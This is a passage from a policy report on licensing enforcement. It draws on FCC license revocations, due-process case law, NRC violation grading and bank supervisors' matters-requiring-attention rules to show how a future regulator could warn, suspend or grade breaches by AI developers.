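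A licensee can also lose its claim to another chance by misleading the regulator. China Unicom, another of the companies, gave incomplete and inaccurate answers about its ownership and about who could see its customer records. In *China Unicom (Americas) Ops. v. FCC* (2024), the Ninth Circuit held that the company had already had several opportunities to explain itself and was not entitled to "yet another opportunity". In *Pacific Networks Corp. and ComNet (USA) LLC v. Federal Communications Commission* (2023), the D.C. Circuit accepted the FCC's reason for refusing a compromise agreement on safeguards, which was that the agreement would not be self-enforcing and the agency could not monitor everything the companies did.

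The same reasoning applies to an AI cure period, which depends heavily on the developer's own account of what it has fixed. That account is hard to believe if the developer lied about the breach. But the companies in these cases were foreign and state-owned, and they had access to Americans' communications. When the carriers in the third case pointed out that earlier dishonesty cases had ended in fines, the court distinguished those cases because they involved no threat to national security. An American developer that misstated something less sensitive would have a stronger claim to a second chance.

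### What due process adds

Separately, the Fifth Amendment bars the federal government from taking away property without due process of law, and a license can count as property. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), a case about disability benefits, the Supreme Court set out three factors for deciding how much process a person should get: the importance of the private interest; the risk of a mistake under the existing procedure and the likely value of extra safeguards; and the government's interest, including the cost of those safeguards.

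China Telecom had a significant interest in its license, but it did not dispute the main facts, so the D.C. Circuit saw little value in a live hearing and accepted written submissions instead. In AI cases, the main facts may often be disputed. For example, if a developer and a regulator disagree about whether a jailbreak gives attackers any new capability, both sides may need to question the experts who ran the tests.

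Due process sometimes allows a suspension before a hearing. In *Barry v. Barchi* (1979), New York officials suspended a harness-racing trainer for 15 days after his horse failed a drug test. The Supreme Court allowed them to suspend him before a hearing because the test gave them good reason to suspect him and the state had a strong interest in honest racing. But the Court held that New York violated due process by setting no deadline for the hearing afterward, since he could have served the whole suspension before anyone ruled on his case. A suspended AI developer needs a prompt hearing for the same reason. The FRONTIER Act allows 30 days for a decision after a request, which might be too slow for a shutdown of two or three weeks.

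None of this helps a developer that has no property interest in its license. To decide whether a developer has one, Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, apply the Supreme Court's test from *Board of Regents v. Roth*, which requires a "legitimate claim of entitlement", not just a hope. The professor in that case had a one-year contract and no right to a hearing when the university chose not to renew it. If the regulator could suspend a license only for listed breaches, the developer would probably have such a claim. Mark and Scher think courts are unlikely to recognize one before a model exists, although a company that had already spent heavily on preparing to train might argue otherwise. They advise Congress to specify at what stage the entitlement begins.

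They also suggest licenses that lapse unless the holder renews them on time, so that no developer gains an indefinite entitlement. Section 558(c) limits how much this would help, because its last sentence keeps a license for a continuing activity in force after a timely renewal application until the agency makes its final decision. If the regulator were slow to decide, a one-year license would last much longer than a year.

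Mark and Scher cite decisions that let officials seize diseased food without a hearing in an emergency. They argue that courts would probably allow the same for AI because uncontrollable AI is far more dangerous than bad food. But a greater danger is not necessarily a more urgent one. An AI regulator would need evidence about a particular model comparable to the evidence a food inspector can give about a particular batch.

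### Immediate action in nuclear power and banking

Two older regulatory systems, one of them nuclear licensing, have standing procedures for acting before giving a warning. Section 186 of the Atomic Energy Act requires the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to follow the warning requirement in section 558(c) when it revokes a license, and the agency's own rule for holders of certain radioactive materials repeats that section almost word for word. In emergencies, the NRC relies mainly on the exceptions. In its long-standing form, 10 CFR 2.202 lets the NRC make an order effective immediately if public health, safety or interest requires it or if the breach was willful.

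Banking law relies more on forecasts of harm. Under 12 U.S.C. 1818(c), a regulator that has served formal charges on a bank can issue a temporary cease-and-desist order if waiting for the case to finish would probably endanger the bank or its depositors. The order can stop a practice or require the bank to fix the problem, but the bank keeps its charter and stays open.

| | Nuclear: immediately effective order | Banking: temporary cease-and-desist order |
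|---|---|---|
| Required finding | Public health, safety or interest requires it, or the breach was willful | The conduct is likely to cause insolvency, significant losses, a weaker bank or harm to depositors before the case ends; or the bank's records are too poor to judge its condition |
| What it can do | Suspend or change all or part of a license | Stop a practice or require corrective action |
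| Duration | Until a further order, with no fixed limit | Until the case ends or, for poor records, until the bank corrects them if that is sooner |
| Route of challenge | A motion to an NRC hearing officer, due with the licensee's answer, normally within 20 days | A request to a federal district court within 10 days |

A nuclear licensee has a harder challenge than a bank, which can go directly to a judge who does not work for the regulator. The nuclear hearing officer cannot pause the order while considering the licensee's motion, and must uphold the order's immediate effect if there is "adequate evidence" for it, meaning reliable information that would lead a reasonably cautious person to believe the charges and the need for the order. The FRONTIER Act uses the same phrase for its provisional orders.

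If a bank's books are too incomplete for examiners to determine its condition, regulators can order it to stop the activity that caused the problem, or to restore the books, without first showing that the bank is failing. A similar power would be especially useful for AI because it would let a regulator restrict a model whose developer had lost its access logs or withheld its test results, even if nobody could yet prove that the model was dangerous.

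In cases of extreme importance to national defense or public safety, section 186 of the Atomic Energy Act also lets the NRC take back nuclear material or run a plant itself without first going through the usual procedures, though it must pay for the use of the plant. The closest AI equivalent would be taking custody of a model's weights.

### What a new licensing statute could change

Congress could change almost all of these default rules, but under section 559 of the same Act, a later law displaces the warning requirement only if it does so "expressly". A licensing statute could define willfulness for the whole country, or list breaches that need no warning, such as disabling a required security control. It could also set how long a warning lasts, so the regulator would not have to argue about whether a three-year-old letter still counts.

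Loose wording would undermine a materiality requirement. *Suspension or revocation of licenses*, a section of the U.S. Code's law on agricultural warehouses, allows suspension after notice and a hearing for a "material violation of, or failure to comply" with the law. If any failure to comply is enough, the word "material" adds nothing. The FRONTIER Act's rules for auditors have the same flaw.

Congress could also provide a faster and more independent review. The U.S. Code's *Amendments, modifications, suspensions, and revocations of certificates* lets pilots and airlines appeal a Federal Aviation Administration order to the National Transportation Safety Board, a separate body that can reverse a suspension or replace it with a fine. If the order took effect immediately as an emergency measure, the holder has 48 hours to contest the emergency designation, and the board must rule within five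 days. A review this quick would do much to satisfy the constitutional right to due process, which a statute cannot remove.

### One security breach, from discovery to suspension

Smith suggests access controls as a license condition. Suppose an inspector finds that 40 contractors who left a project six weeks ago can still copy the weights of a developer's most capable model. Nobody knows whether any of them did, because two weeks of logs are missing. The regulator wants to bar everyone except a small repair team from the storage servers. This would halt training but leave the public service running.

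Section 558(b) forbids any sanction that the law does not authorize, so the regulator must have statutory authority for this suspension. The Communications Act does not mention revoking the kind of authority China Unicom held, and the Ninth Circuit found an implied power to revoke it only over a strong dissent. An AI regulator should not have to establish an implied power during an emergency. It needs a clear power to suspend part of a license, since taking the model off the market would not stop a former contractor from copying the weights.

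An earlier written warning counts only if it was about the same problem. If the regulator wrote last year about old accounts on these servers, and the developer had time to close them, the regulator can proceed as the Department of Agriculture did in Tennessee. A letter about late incident reports would not count, because it described different facts.

If there was no warning, an oversight by the team that closes accounts was probably not a willful breach. If an email showed that a manager had postponed the fix until after a product launch, the breach would be willful in the Ninth Circuit, and probably in the Fourth as well, because the manager knew of the duty and chose to ignore it.

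Even if the breach was not willful, safety may require action before a warning. There is a strong case for acting the same day, because while the accounts are open, any of the 40 people could take the weights, and nobody could get them back. The regulator should put the evidence in the order, including the missing logs, and explain why a few days' notice would be too long.

If the developer has a property interest in the license, it should be able to contest the order at a hearing within days. Written evidence may be enough if everyone agrees that the accounts were open. But if the developer says that another control would have blocked any copying, the hearing officer may need testimony from the engineers.

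The answers can change within hours. If the developer closes all 40 accounts while the inspector is still in the building, and can show that no others remain open, most of the emergency is over. Unless the developer had already been warned or had breached the condition willfully, the regulator would then have to send a notice and allow time to repair the logging before beginning a suspension case. The regulator could still fine the developer immediately for the six weeks the accounts were open, if the statute allowed it.

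## How nuclear regulators grade violations

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) expects licensees to correct every violation, however small, but it rarely suspends a license over one. It grades each violation, and the grade largely determines what follows: a correction with no paperwork, an entry in an inspection report, a formal notice, a fine or an order.

The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) grades violations under its Enforcement Policy, which dates from 1980. The policy is not a regulation, so the NRC can depart from it when a case seems to warrant it. *Staff Requirements* (Safford, 2025) records the commissioners' approval of the latest revision, which took effect on February 27, 2026 (NRC, 2026). Chairman Wright attached the full text, with his edits, to his vote in favor (*Proposed Revisions to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Enforcement Policy*).

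### The falsified surveys at Hatch

In August 2024 the NRC cited Southern Nuclear, the operator of the Hatch nuclear plant, after a senior radiation protection technician falsified records of radiation and contamination surveys. The NRC's *Enforcement Program Annual Report* for 2024 lists two violations, one for the inaccurate records and one for the inadequate surveys.

In every case, the NRC identifies a violation, assesses its significance, and then decides what to do about it, a step the agency calls disposition. It learns of violations through inspections, investigations, tips that prove correct, and reports from licensees.

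The NRC considers four factors when it assesses a violation. The first is the violation's actual consequences, such as a release of radiation above the legal limit or damage to the reactor core. The second is its potential consequences, meaning whether it created a credible route to serious harm. At Hatch, for example, a worker who relied on a false survey could have walked into a contaminated area without the right protection.

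The third factor is the effect on the NRC's ability to oversee the plant. False records count, and so do honest reporting mistakes, because much of the monitoring the NRC and its licensees rely on requires complete and timely records. The seriousness of a reporting failure depends partly on what the licensee should have reported and whether the failure changed a regulatory decision.

The last factor is willfulness, which in NRC usage covers careless disregard of a requirement as well as deliberate violation and falsification. The NRC considers the person's seniority and training and whether anyone gained from the violation. It therefore treats a willful violation by a plant manager as more serious than one by a junior employee.

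The NRC graded the two Hatch violations together at severity level III, the third of its four levels. The 2026 version of the policy makes level III the usual minimum for willful violations and for cases where a licensee's official interferes with a decision that would probably have come out differently otherwise. The general definitions in the NRC (2020) version covered only safety and security consequences, so the revision gives more weight to honesty.

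### Severity levels I to IV

The policy defines each level by the consequences that the violation had or could have had, and gives examples for each field the NRC regulates. These are some of the examples for reactors:

| Severity level | Actual or possible consequences | Example |
|---|---|---|
| I | Serious | An essential safety system cannot do its job when an emergency calls for it |
| II | Significant | The same kind of system would have been unable to do its job if an emergency had called for it |
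| III | Moderate | An operator neither shuts down a reactor that is outside its operating limits nor takes the permitted alternative steps |
| IV | Little or none, but more than minor | An operator fails to keep required records, which hampers an inspection |

The first two examples describe the same broken equipment. The only difference is whether an emergency happened while it was broken, which is mostly luck.

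Elsewhere the policy is meant to limit the role of luck. If a case nearly matches an example and only luck kept it from matching fully, the NRC should grade it as a full match. This rule does not fit well with the first two examples, because a broken system still gets the lower grade if nobody happened to need it. The gap in grade between harm and near miss is even larger in the security examples. Theft of a large quantity of weapons-usable material is level I, while letting someone into a secure area before finishing the required background checks is level III.

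The same level can represent different degrees of danger in different fields. For example, a company can be graded at level I if an executive punishes an employee for raising a safety concern and other workers across the site become less willing to speak up. No equipment has failed in such a case, but the workers' silence could keep the NRC from learning about the next failure.

Minor violations rank below level IV. The Wright text keeps the rule that licensees must correct them, although they normally lead to no enforcement action and do not appear in inspection reports. A violation stops being minor if the licensee willfully lets it continue by refusing to correct it within a reasonable time.

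### From a correction to an order

Most level IV violations become non-cited violations. The inspection report describes the problem and the repair, and the licensee doesn't have to reply. A violation qualifies only if the licensee restores compliance in a reasonable time and the violation was not willful, with narrow exceptions for low-ranking employees acting alone. Repeated violations may not qualify.

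If the NRC has approved a licensee's corrective action program, the internal system for logging problems and tracking repairs, the licensee's level IV violations can go uncited even if a government inspector found them. A licensee without an approved program normally has to find the violation itself to avoid a citation.

The next step up is a notice of violation. The licensee must normally explain in writing why the violation happened, what it has done and still plans to do about it, and when it will be in full compliance. It can also contest the finding.

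For violations at levels I to III, the NRC also considers a fine. If a level III violation was not willful, and the licensee has had no other serious enforcement action in the past two years or two inspections, whichever is longer, the NRC considers only how the licensee corrected the problem. The licensee pays no fine if the correction was prompt and comprehensive, and the standard amount otherwise. In more serious cases, the NRC also considers whether the licensee deserves credit for finding the problem. A licensee that gets credit for both discovery and correction pays nothing. It pays the standard amount if it gets credit for only one, and double if it gets credit for neither. The NRC can depart from these results at its discretion.

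Southern Nuclear paid no fine for the falsification at its Hatch nuclear plant. If the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) treated the falsification as willful and followed its usual method, it must have given the company credit both for identifying the violation and for correcting it.

The fines are small compared with those in the AI bills. In January 2025 the NRC (2025) proposed fining Paramount Builders $9,000 for possessing or using radioactive material for purposes its license did not allow. The same notice listed ten level IV violations. The NRC does not want a fine to put a licensee out of business or make it less able to operate safely. To stop an activity, it issues an order, which can change, suspend or revoke a license.

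Before deciding a serious case, the NRC usually offers the licensee a conference to discuss the facts and corrective steps. It can also offer mediation, and any settlement becomes a confirmatory order that binds the licensee to its promises. In 2024 Curium, a maker of medical isotopes, agreed to wide-ranging changes after a highly contaminated component, carried out of a shielded chamber in a shipping cask, spread contamination across the site. In return, the NRC did not cite or fine the company for ten apparent violations.

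Mistras, a testing company, got similar terms that year in a case about willfully falsified calibration certificates for equipment used at nuclear plants. This seems lenient for an agency whose policy is that it "cannot tolerate willful violations". The NRC defends mediation on the grounds that it produces broader corrective actions than the ordinary process.

In 2024, an NRC enforcement case took 101 days on average, or 229 days if the agency's investigators had been involved. By comparison, the government shut down and restored Anthropic's Fable 5 in less than three weeks. A regulator that had to finish grading a breach before acting would be too slow in an emergency. The NRC can act before it finishes grading because it can make an order effective immediately.

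### Two grounds for a shutdown

Under the policy, a violation can justify an immediate shutdown or suspension if it is so significant that the public no longer has adequate protection, or if it resulted from a failure of the licensee's controls serious enough to cast doubt on the licensee's ability to provide that protection. Both grounds were already in the 2020 policy.

On the second ground, a violation that did little harm can still lead to a shutdown. Suppose a plant leaves a valve in the wrong position for an hour and nothing happens, but the investigation shows that the maintenance team has been signing off checks it never did. The NRC can then no longer assume that any of the plant's valves are in the right position. The case for a shutdown would come from the false checks, which the NRC discovered by investigating the valve.

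Under the policy, the NRC may also suspend or revoke a license when a licensee's failure to provide or correct information is serious enough to raise doubts about its commitment to safety or its "fundamental trustworthiness".

Neither ground for suspension depends on the severity level, which reflects how bad the violation was rather than whether the public is protected now. A safety system's failure in an emergency last month is a level I violation even if the operator has since replaced the system and the plant is safe to run. The NRC can also let a plant keep running during a violation that poses no undue risk. The staff must consult the commissioners before shutting down a plant if doing so would create dangers of its own.

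Suspensions are rare. In 2024, the NRC took 73 "escalated" enforcement actions, a category that covers fines, orders and the more serious notices of violation. Morgan Lewis, a law firm that represents nuclear licensees, reports the 2025 figures in *NRC Annual Enforcement Report Shows Slight Decline in Escalated Enforcement Actions*.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Notices of violation without a fine | 54 | 56 |
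| Notices of violation with a proposed fine | 14 | 12 |
| Other actions | 5 | 3 |
| Total | 73 | 71 |
| Total proposed fines | $188,000 | $203,400 |

The five other actions in 2024 were orders, and none suspended a license. Three of them confirmed mediated settlements, one imposed a fine, and one banned an individual from NRC-licensed work. Morgan Lewis does not break down the three from 2025, so there were at most three suspensions that year. Most actions in both years involved users of nuclear materials, and no reactor operator received a proposed fine in either.

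These numbers probably make the NRC look more lenient than it is. A reactor's license already requires the operator to shut down if certain equipment stays broken too long, so the NRC seldom needs to order a shutdown.

A licensee with a clean recent record can avoid a fine for a level III violation just by fixing it well, even if an NRC inspector found it. The high share of notices without fines therefore doesn't show that most licensees find and correct violations themselves, although the agency calls it a good sign for that reason.

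### False, missing and late reports

When a licensee gives the NRC false information or leaves out something it had to report, the NRC asks what it would have done if it had known the truth. The grade depends on that answer and on the licensee's state of mind. The examples in the Wright text produce roughly this grid:

| What the NRC would probably have done | Honest mistake | Careless disregard or deliberate |
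|---|---|---|
| Ordered a suspension or other immediate action | II | I |
| Reconsidered its position or made a substantial further inquiry | III | II |
| Widened the next routine inspection | IV | Usually at least III |

An honest mistake can therefore rank above a deliberate lie about something less important.

Licensees have a strong reason to correct their own errors quickly. If a licensee finds and fixes a mistake before the NRC has relied on the information or questioned it, the NRC generally takes no action. After that point it normally takes some action, even if the licensee has corrected the mistake.

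The NRC does not normally cite a licensee for failing to report an event it did not know about. It normally does cite a licensee that knew about the event but did not realize that reporting was required. This distinction could reward a company for not looking closely for problems, although separate duties to test and inspect equipment reduce that risk.

A late report can get a lower grade than a missing one, and in 2026 the NRC went further. Pham (2026), in *Enforcement Guidance Memorandum (EGM) 2025-002*, told staff to stop citing reactor operators for breaking five rules on immediate notification of non-emergencies. The rules cover:

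- discharges of emergency cooling water into the reactor system;
- other activations of certain safety systems;
- conditions that could have stopped safety systems from working;
- the transport of a contaminated person to a hospital;
- events that lead to a news release or a notification to another agency.

Inspectors did not have to record these violations either, because late reporting could count as minor. The memorandum was due to expire on November 23, 2026, or earlier if new rules ended the requirements.

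Pham's stated reason is the staff's conclusion that dropping some of these notifications would save the industry and the agency money without making plants less safe. But the memorandum covers any violation of the five rules, so an operator that never made the call would escape a citation just like one that called a day late. A condition that could have disabled a safety system is also close to the level II example in the policy. Operators must still send a written report on most safety-system events, normally within 60 days, and the memorandum does not excuse false information.

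### Green, white, yellow and red

The NRC grades most violations at power reactors by color and not by severity level. The color depends on how much the problem increased the risk of an accident. For many findings, the NRC measures this by the increase in core damage frequency, the estimated chance per year that the reactor's fuel will overheat and suffer serious damage. Each of the long-standing thresholds is ten times the one before:

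| Color | Increase in core damage frequency, per year | Description in the 2020 policy |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Below 10^-6 (one in a million) | Very low significance |
| White | 10^-6 to 10^-5 | Low to moderate |
| Yellow | 10^-5 to 10^-4 | Substantial |
| Red | Above 10^-4 (one in 10,000) | High |

The 2026 revision removed the verbal descriptions from the policy, and the NRC's *Enforcement Manual Change Notice* (2026) lists updated definitions of white and yellow.

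The calculation takes into account how long the problem lasted, so the same fault can get a different color depending on how quickly somebody notices it. Suppose a broken pump raises the core damage frequency by 5 × 10^-5 per year for as long as it stays broken. If that lasts 30 days, the increase averaged over the year is 5 × 10^-5 × 30/365, or about 4 × 10^-6, which is white. If the operator fixes the pump after three days, the average increase is about 4 × 10^-7, which is green. If the pump stays broken all year, the increase is the full 5 × 10^-5, which is yellow.

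The NRC does not normally issue a fine for a violation graded by color, but a worse color can lead to more inspections. The agency assigns a severity level to a violation that had actual consequences, affected its oversight or was willful, because a risk calculation cannot measure dishonesty. One event can get both grades. If a worker willfully skips part of a repair and a safety system fails as a result, the NRC assigns a severity level to the willful act and a color to the failed system. The severity level should not influence the color.

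Nearly all findings are green. In 2024 the NRC issued no red findings for the twelfth year in a row, and only four of its notices to reactor operators involved white findings. NEI Magazine's *NRC issues 2025 reactor report* says that 90 of the 95 reactors were in the top performance category for 2025 and the other five were in the second. Security results were similar. The NRC carried out 156 security inspections at power plants in 2025, made 59 findings of very low significance, and took two escalated actions.

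The method depends on a good model of how accidents happen. Engineers have spent decades estimating how often pumps and valves fail and which combinations of failures would damage a reactor core. The NRC has to use other criteria for subjects such as security and emergency planning, which have no established failure rates. Much of what an AI license would cover, including the theft of weights by an insider, is closer to those subjects than to equipment failure.

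### The British method

Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation first compares the risk a site poses with the risk it would pose if it complied with the law. A wider gap calls for a stronger response. The mildest response is advice or a letter, followed by an improvement notice, which sets a deadline for a repair, and then a prohibition notice, which stops an activity. The regulator can also prosecute. Inspectors consider how well established the relevant standard is, then adjust for the licensee's record and whether it broke the rules to save money. Finally, they check that the result serves the public interest.

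British inspectors choose a response to a present risk, much as the NRC does when it considers a suspension, and put less weight on classifying the past violation. This makes it easier to match the response to the danger, but harder for a licensee to predict the consequences of a particular violation. British inspectors also consider how settled a standard is. This would help in AI, where a developer might break a rule about model evaluations that experts still disagree over.

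### What counts as more than minor

The line between minor and green findings matters despite the small stakes, because the NRC keeps a public record of green findings but usually not of minor ones. Inspectors used to rely more on their own judgment to draw this line. Morgan Lewis' *NRC Calibrates Performance Deficiency Screening Under the Reactor Oversight Process* (2026) describes the new screening rules, which took effect on May 18, 2026.

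The inspector first decides whether there is a "performance deficiency", which means that the plant failed to meet a requirement or standard and could reasonably have foreseen and corrected the cause. The inspector then applies specific tests to decide whether the deficiency is more than minor. A minor deficiency is not a finding, and the NRC does not evaluate it further.

A fault that affects a safety system is minor if the system can still do its job without help. If the system stayed usable only after repairs, a temporary workaround or a new engineering analysis, the finding is green. A fault that makes a sudden reactor shutdown more likely is minor if it neither disables a supporting system nor makes the loss of one more likely. Damage to flood or earthquake protection is green if it lasts more than 24 hours but less than 14 days. The rules set numerical risk thresholds for some maintenance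 decisions. If NRC staff disagree about a result, a review board at headquarters decides on the proposed screening path.

The case for the change is partly about fairness. In 2024, reactors in the NRC's Region IV averaged 11 low-level enforcement actions each, compared with about 5 to 6 in the other three regions. Region IV might have worse plants, stricter inspectors, or both, and clear tests would reduce any difference caused by the inspectors. Crowell (2025) made a similar argument about the Enforcement Policy in *Commissioner Crowell's Comments on SECY-24-0009*. He wanted severity levels to track risk as closely as possible and similar violations to get similar results.

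Another argument for grading violations is that an hour inspectors spend documenting a harmless fault can't be spent on a dangerous one. In 2024 Congress told the NRC to look for ways to match its oversight resources to safety significance, and in 2025 the president ordered it to cut unnecessary burdens. The new rules do not change how white, yellow and red findings are graded.

The main worry is that small problems are sometimes early signs of a large one. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking boric acid had eaten a football-sized cavity into the lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin steel liner to hold in the coolant. Rust and boric acid had been clogging filters for years, and staff had kept replacing them. A single clogged filter would probably be minor under almost any screening rule, but the repeated clogging was a sign of the leak.

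The NRC's commissioners have recognized a version of this risk. In 2021, they told staff to consider dropping some non-emergency notifications, but to stop if the change would unacceptably degrade the agency's "situational awareness".

The screening rules seem easier to defend than the reporting memorandum. Plants still have to correct minor deficiencies, and those that log them in a corrective action program keep a record that inspectors can search for patterns. The NRC loses its independent record of them, which would matter most at a plant with poor logs. When a plant does not report an event, the NRC may be unable to judge its significance for itself until a written report arrives weeks later, if one is required at all.

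A new AI regulator would have less room for either change. The NRC oversees 95 reactors with a long operating history, and it has inspectors stationed at the plants. An AI regulator would start without that history and not yet know which small breaches tend to precede large ones. It could let developers correct minor breaches without penalty, but it would need to record those breaches.

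## How bank supervisors grade violations

Two US bank regulators grade a problem mainly by how likely it is to cause serious financial harm. If an imprudent practice is likely to cause such harm, they can seek a public order against the bank. If the harm is less likely but can still reasonably be expected, they can send the bank a matter requiring attention (MRA), a private written finding of a problem that the bank must correct. Both tests come from a rule that took effect on November 2, 2026.

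The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) supervises 986 national banks and similar institutions. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) insures deposits and supervises another 2,700 institutions, mostly state-chartered banks. The two agencies wrote the rule (Federal Register, 2026) so that examiners would spend less time on policies and paperwork and more on threats to a bank's finances. Their approach is useful to a future AI regulator because bank examiners also try to catch problems early, inside companies whose records outsiders cannot see.

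### Two tests for two responses

Federal law has long let regulators act against an "unsafe or unsound practice" but does not define the phrase. Some courts relied on a definition that John Horne, then chairman of the Federal Home Loan Bank Board, gave Congress in 1966. Horne described conduct that was contrary to accepted standards of prudent operation and whose "possible consequences" included abnormal risk, loss or damage. The new rule still requires imprudence, but the harm must be likely and material instead of only possible. For an MRA, the rule requires a lower probability of harm.

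| | Unsafe or unsound practice | MRA |
|---|---|---|
| Conduct | Contrary to generally accepted standards of prudent operation | The same, or an actual violation of a banking law |
| Chance of harm if the conduct continues | "Likely" | "Could reasonably be expected", under current or reasonably foreseeable conditions |
| Kind of harm | Material harm to the bank's finances, or a material risk of loss to the fund that insures deposits | The same, but a violation of law needs no such harm |
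| If imprudence has already caused material financial harm | Meets the test | Meets the test |
| What the finding supports | A cease-and-desist order, some fines, even the loss of deposit insurance | A private instruction to correct the problem |

A bank that loses money on a sensible loan meets neither test, because both require imprudence. The agencies refused to publish a list of prudent standards and left examiners to judge what is prudent. They agreed that a bank need not follow best practice to be prudent. But a practice can be imprudent even if most banks follow it.

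Financial harm means losses or other damage to a bank's capital, assets, earnings or liquidity, or an increase in its exposure to market changes. Damage to its reputation counts only if it affects one of these.

The agencies also refused to attach a percentage to "likely". Some commenters wanted at least 51%, but the agencies thought nobody could measure the chance of future events that precisely. The harm must be more than speculative or possible, which seems to leave room for a probability below one half. For an MRA, the harm does not have to be the most probable outcome. The agencies argue, for example, that a steep rise in interest rates was reasonably foreseeable throughout 2022, so examiners could have issued an MRA to a bank that stood to suffer badly from one.

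Two thresholds make sense because the two responses have different costs. Suppose an imprudent practice could cost a bank $100 million, and either response would prevent the loss. If satisfying an MRA costs $2 million, the MRA is worth issuing once the chance of loss passes 2%. If a public order costs $30 million in legal fees, restrictions and lost customers, the chance has to pass 30%. Even then, a regulator would choose the MRA if it worked as well. The order is for cases in which the bank might delay or ignore an MRA, which is more dangerous when harm is likely.

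### A threshold that falls as risk rises

The agencies tied the threshold for "material" harm to the risks that come from a bank's size, complexity, activities, capital structure and other financial factors, rather than to a fixed amount. As those risks rise, smaller harms count as material. Examiners also review the bank's finances in more detail, expect more prudence and demand more thorough corrective action.

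Suppose imprudent lending is likely to cost each of two banks 0.5% of its capital. For a simple community bank with $100 million in capital, the loss is $500,000, and examiners might well consider it immaterial. For a complex bank with $200 billion in capital, the loss is $1 billion, and they might consider it material. They could also issue an MRA to the large bank over bad loans in a single business line, while judging the small bank's loans as a whole. But they should not treat problems in a narrow product as material if the product hardly matters to the bank.

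This adjustment corrects a flaw in any test that compares harm with the size of the firm. A large bank can absorb a loss that would ruin many small ones, so without the adjustment its mistakes would rarely count.

The agencies' draft had the same flaw when applied to individual employees. It would have extended the definition of an unsafe practice to people as well as banks, and commenters pointed out that one person's misconduct rarely harms a large bank materially. A loan officer at a large bank could skip proper checks without penalty, then move to a small bank and do the same thing. The agencies removed individuals from the rule and kept their older standards for them.

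The moving threshold makes decisions harder to predict. Commenters asked for size bands, or a table showing how expectations change with size and complexity. The agencies declined because they thought such guidance might restrict examiners' judgment. A bank can therefore tell which way its threshold moves as its size and complexity change, but not the exact level. But examiners must base each finding on "objective facts and sound reasoning" and share that basis with the bank, so the bank has something specific to appeal.

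### Which violations of law count

A violation of law can support an MRA even if it poses no threat to the bank's finances. The rule's text covers any actual violation of a banking law, but both agencies intend to issue MRAs only for substantive violations. The OCC's *Matters Requiring Attention* (2026), a manual for its examiners, defines a substantive violation as one "whose nature, duration, frequency, or severity could meaningfully impact the bank or its customers". The violation must also meet at least one of four criteria:

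- It is systemic or forms a pattern.
- It has had, or could reasonably be expected to have, a direct, clear, predictable and more than minimal effect on the bank's finances, the accuracy of its records, or its customers.
- It requires more than minimal repayment to the people it harmed, or could reasonably be expected to.
- It involves insider misconduct or self-dealing.

"More than minimal" is a lower threshold than "material" and excludes only trivial effects. A violation can meet it if the bank owes large amounts to a few customers or small amounts to many.

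The OCC sets no minimum size for insider misconduct. It justifies this partly with a government study of banks that failed in 1990 and 1991, which found insider abuse at 175 of them (61%).

A violation that leads to neither an MRA nor an enforcement action is an "other violation". The OCC examiner lists it in an appendix to the examination report, with the legal citation and a brief statement of the facts, and the bank must correct it. But the examiner may not tell the bank how to do this, ask for a plan, or track whether the bank has corrected the violation, and the bank does not have to report back.

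The FDIC is a little stricter than the OCC. If its examiners find that a bank has not corrected an "other" violation as directed, they can issue an MRA for that reason alone. The OCC can issue one only if the violation, alone or with others, now meets the criteria for a substantive violation.

This system saves both the OCC and the bank effort, and the OCC keeps a record of small violations, which the NRC usually does not. But a bank can ignore the instruction at little risk until an examiner happens to look again. A new AI regulator could fix most of this problem with little effort by asking the licensee to confirm in one line that it has complied, and checking a sample of these confirmations.

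On August 27, the day it announced the rule, the OCC also proposed making the limit to substantive violations legally binding. The proposal, *Violations of Laws or Regulations* (2026), would regroup the four criteria into five without changing their content and rename other violations "technical violations".

Under the proposal, a fine does not count as financial harm from a violation, because it comes from the regulator's response. Nor does a loss that nobody could have predicted. For example, if depositors left after learning that their bank had made a few loans in breach of flood insurance law, the lost deposits would generally not make the violation substantive.

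The proposal defines a technical violation as one that could not meaningfully affect the bank or its customers, but it also lets examiners treat a violation as technical even when it meets the substantive criteria. The OCC's summary, *Matters Requiring Attention for Violations of Laws and Regulations* (2026), describes technical violations simply as those that bring neither an MRA nor an enforcement action. A serious violation that an examiner handled leniently could therefore be recorded as technical. An AI regulator would do better to record the seriousness of a breach separately from its own response to it, as the NRC does.

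### Three examples

Suppose a bank blocks a payment under US sanctions and reports it to the Treasury Department three days late. Because the delay is isolated and harmed nobody, examiners list it as an "other violation". The bank has already filed the report, so there may be nothing left to correct. But if a director knowingly held the report back to protect a business partner, that is insider misconduct, and even a single three-day delay would be enough for an MRA.

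Repeated late reports can be a substantive violation even if no single delay did any harm. The OCC gives continuing breaches of the sanctions reporting rules as an example, and would judge them against the number of reports the bank has to file. Suppose that in a year a small bank files 4 of its 20 reports late (20%) and a large bank files 150 of its 5,000 late (3%). Examiners would generally need more late reports to find a pattern at the large bank, but a lower percentage would be enough. They could reasonably find a pattern at both banks.

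An MRA for the late reports would require the bank to file them and take any further steps needed to prevent more late filings, such as adding staff to an overstretched team.

Suppose a bank has a severe security weakness because its payment systems run on software that the manufacturer no longer updates. If no banking law specifically forbids this, the examiner has to ask about financial harm. The agencies use a similar example in the Federal Register. They note that attackers commonly exploit unsupported operating systems, that other controls may not make up for the weakness, and that an attack can interrupt services, expose data and cost a lot to investigate.

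If the old software runs only on an isolated machine that does nothing important, the examiner might make an informal observation. If the bank could reasonably expect an attack that stops payments for days and causes material losses, the examiner could issue an MRA. If such an attack is likely, perhaps because criminals are already using the same flaw against similar banks, the weakness is an unsafe practice and the OCC could seek a public order.

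A security failure can also be serious without threatening the bank's finances. The OCC can address such failures under a separate set of safety standards by issuing a "notice of deficiency" and requiring the bank to submit a plan. Its enforcement manual, *Bank Enforcement Actions and Related Matters* (2026), suggests this approach for serious, systemic or repeated security weaknesses that are unlikely to cause the bank material financial harm. If the bank fails to submit or carry out an acceptable plan, the OCC must order it to correct the deficiency.

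An AI regulator would need this kind of power far more often than a bank regulator does. Thieves who stole a model's weights could do much more damage to the public than to the developer's finances, so a materiality test based on those finances would miss most of the danger.

### From observation to receivership

The OCC generally gives a bank a chance to correct a problem before it takes enforcement action, and again before it moves to a harsher one. The usual steps are:

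| Step | When the OCC uses it | Force |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisory observation | A weakness does not meet the MRA test | Private; the bank does not have to act |
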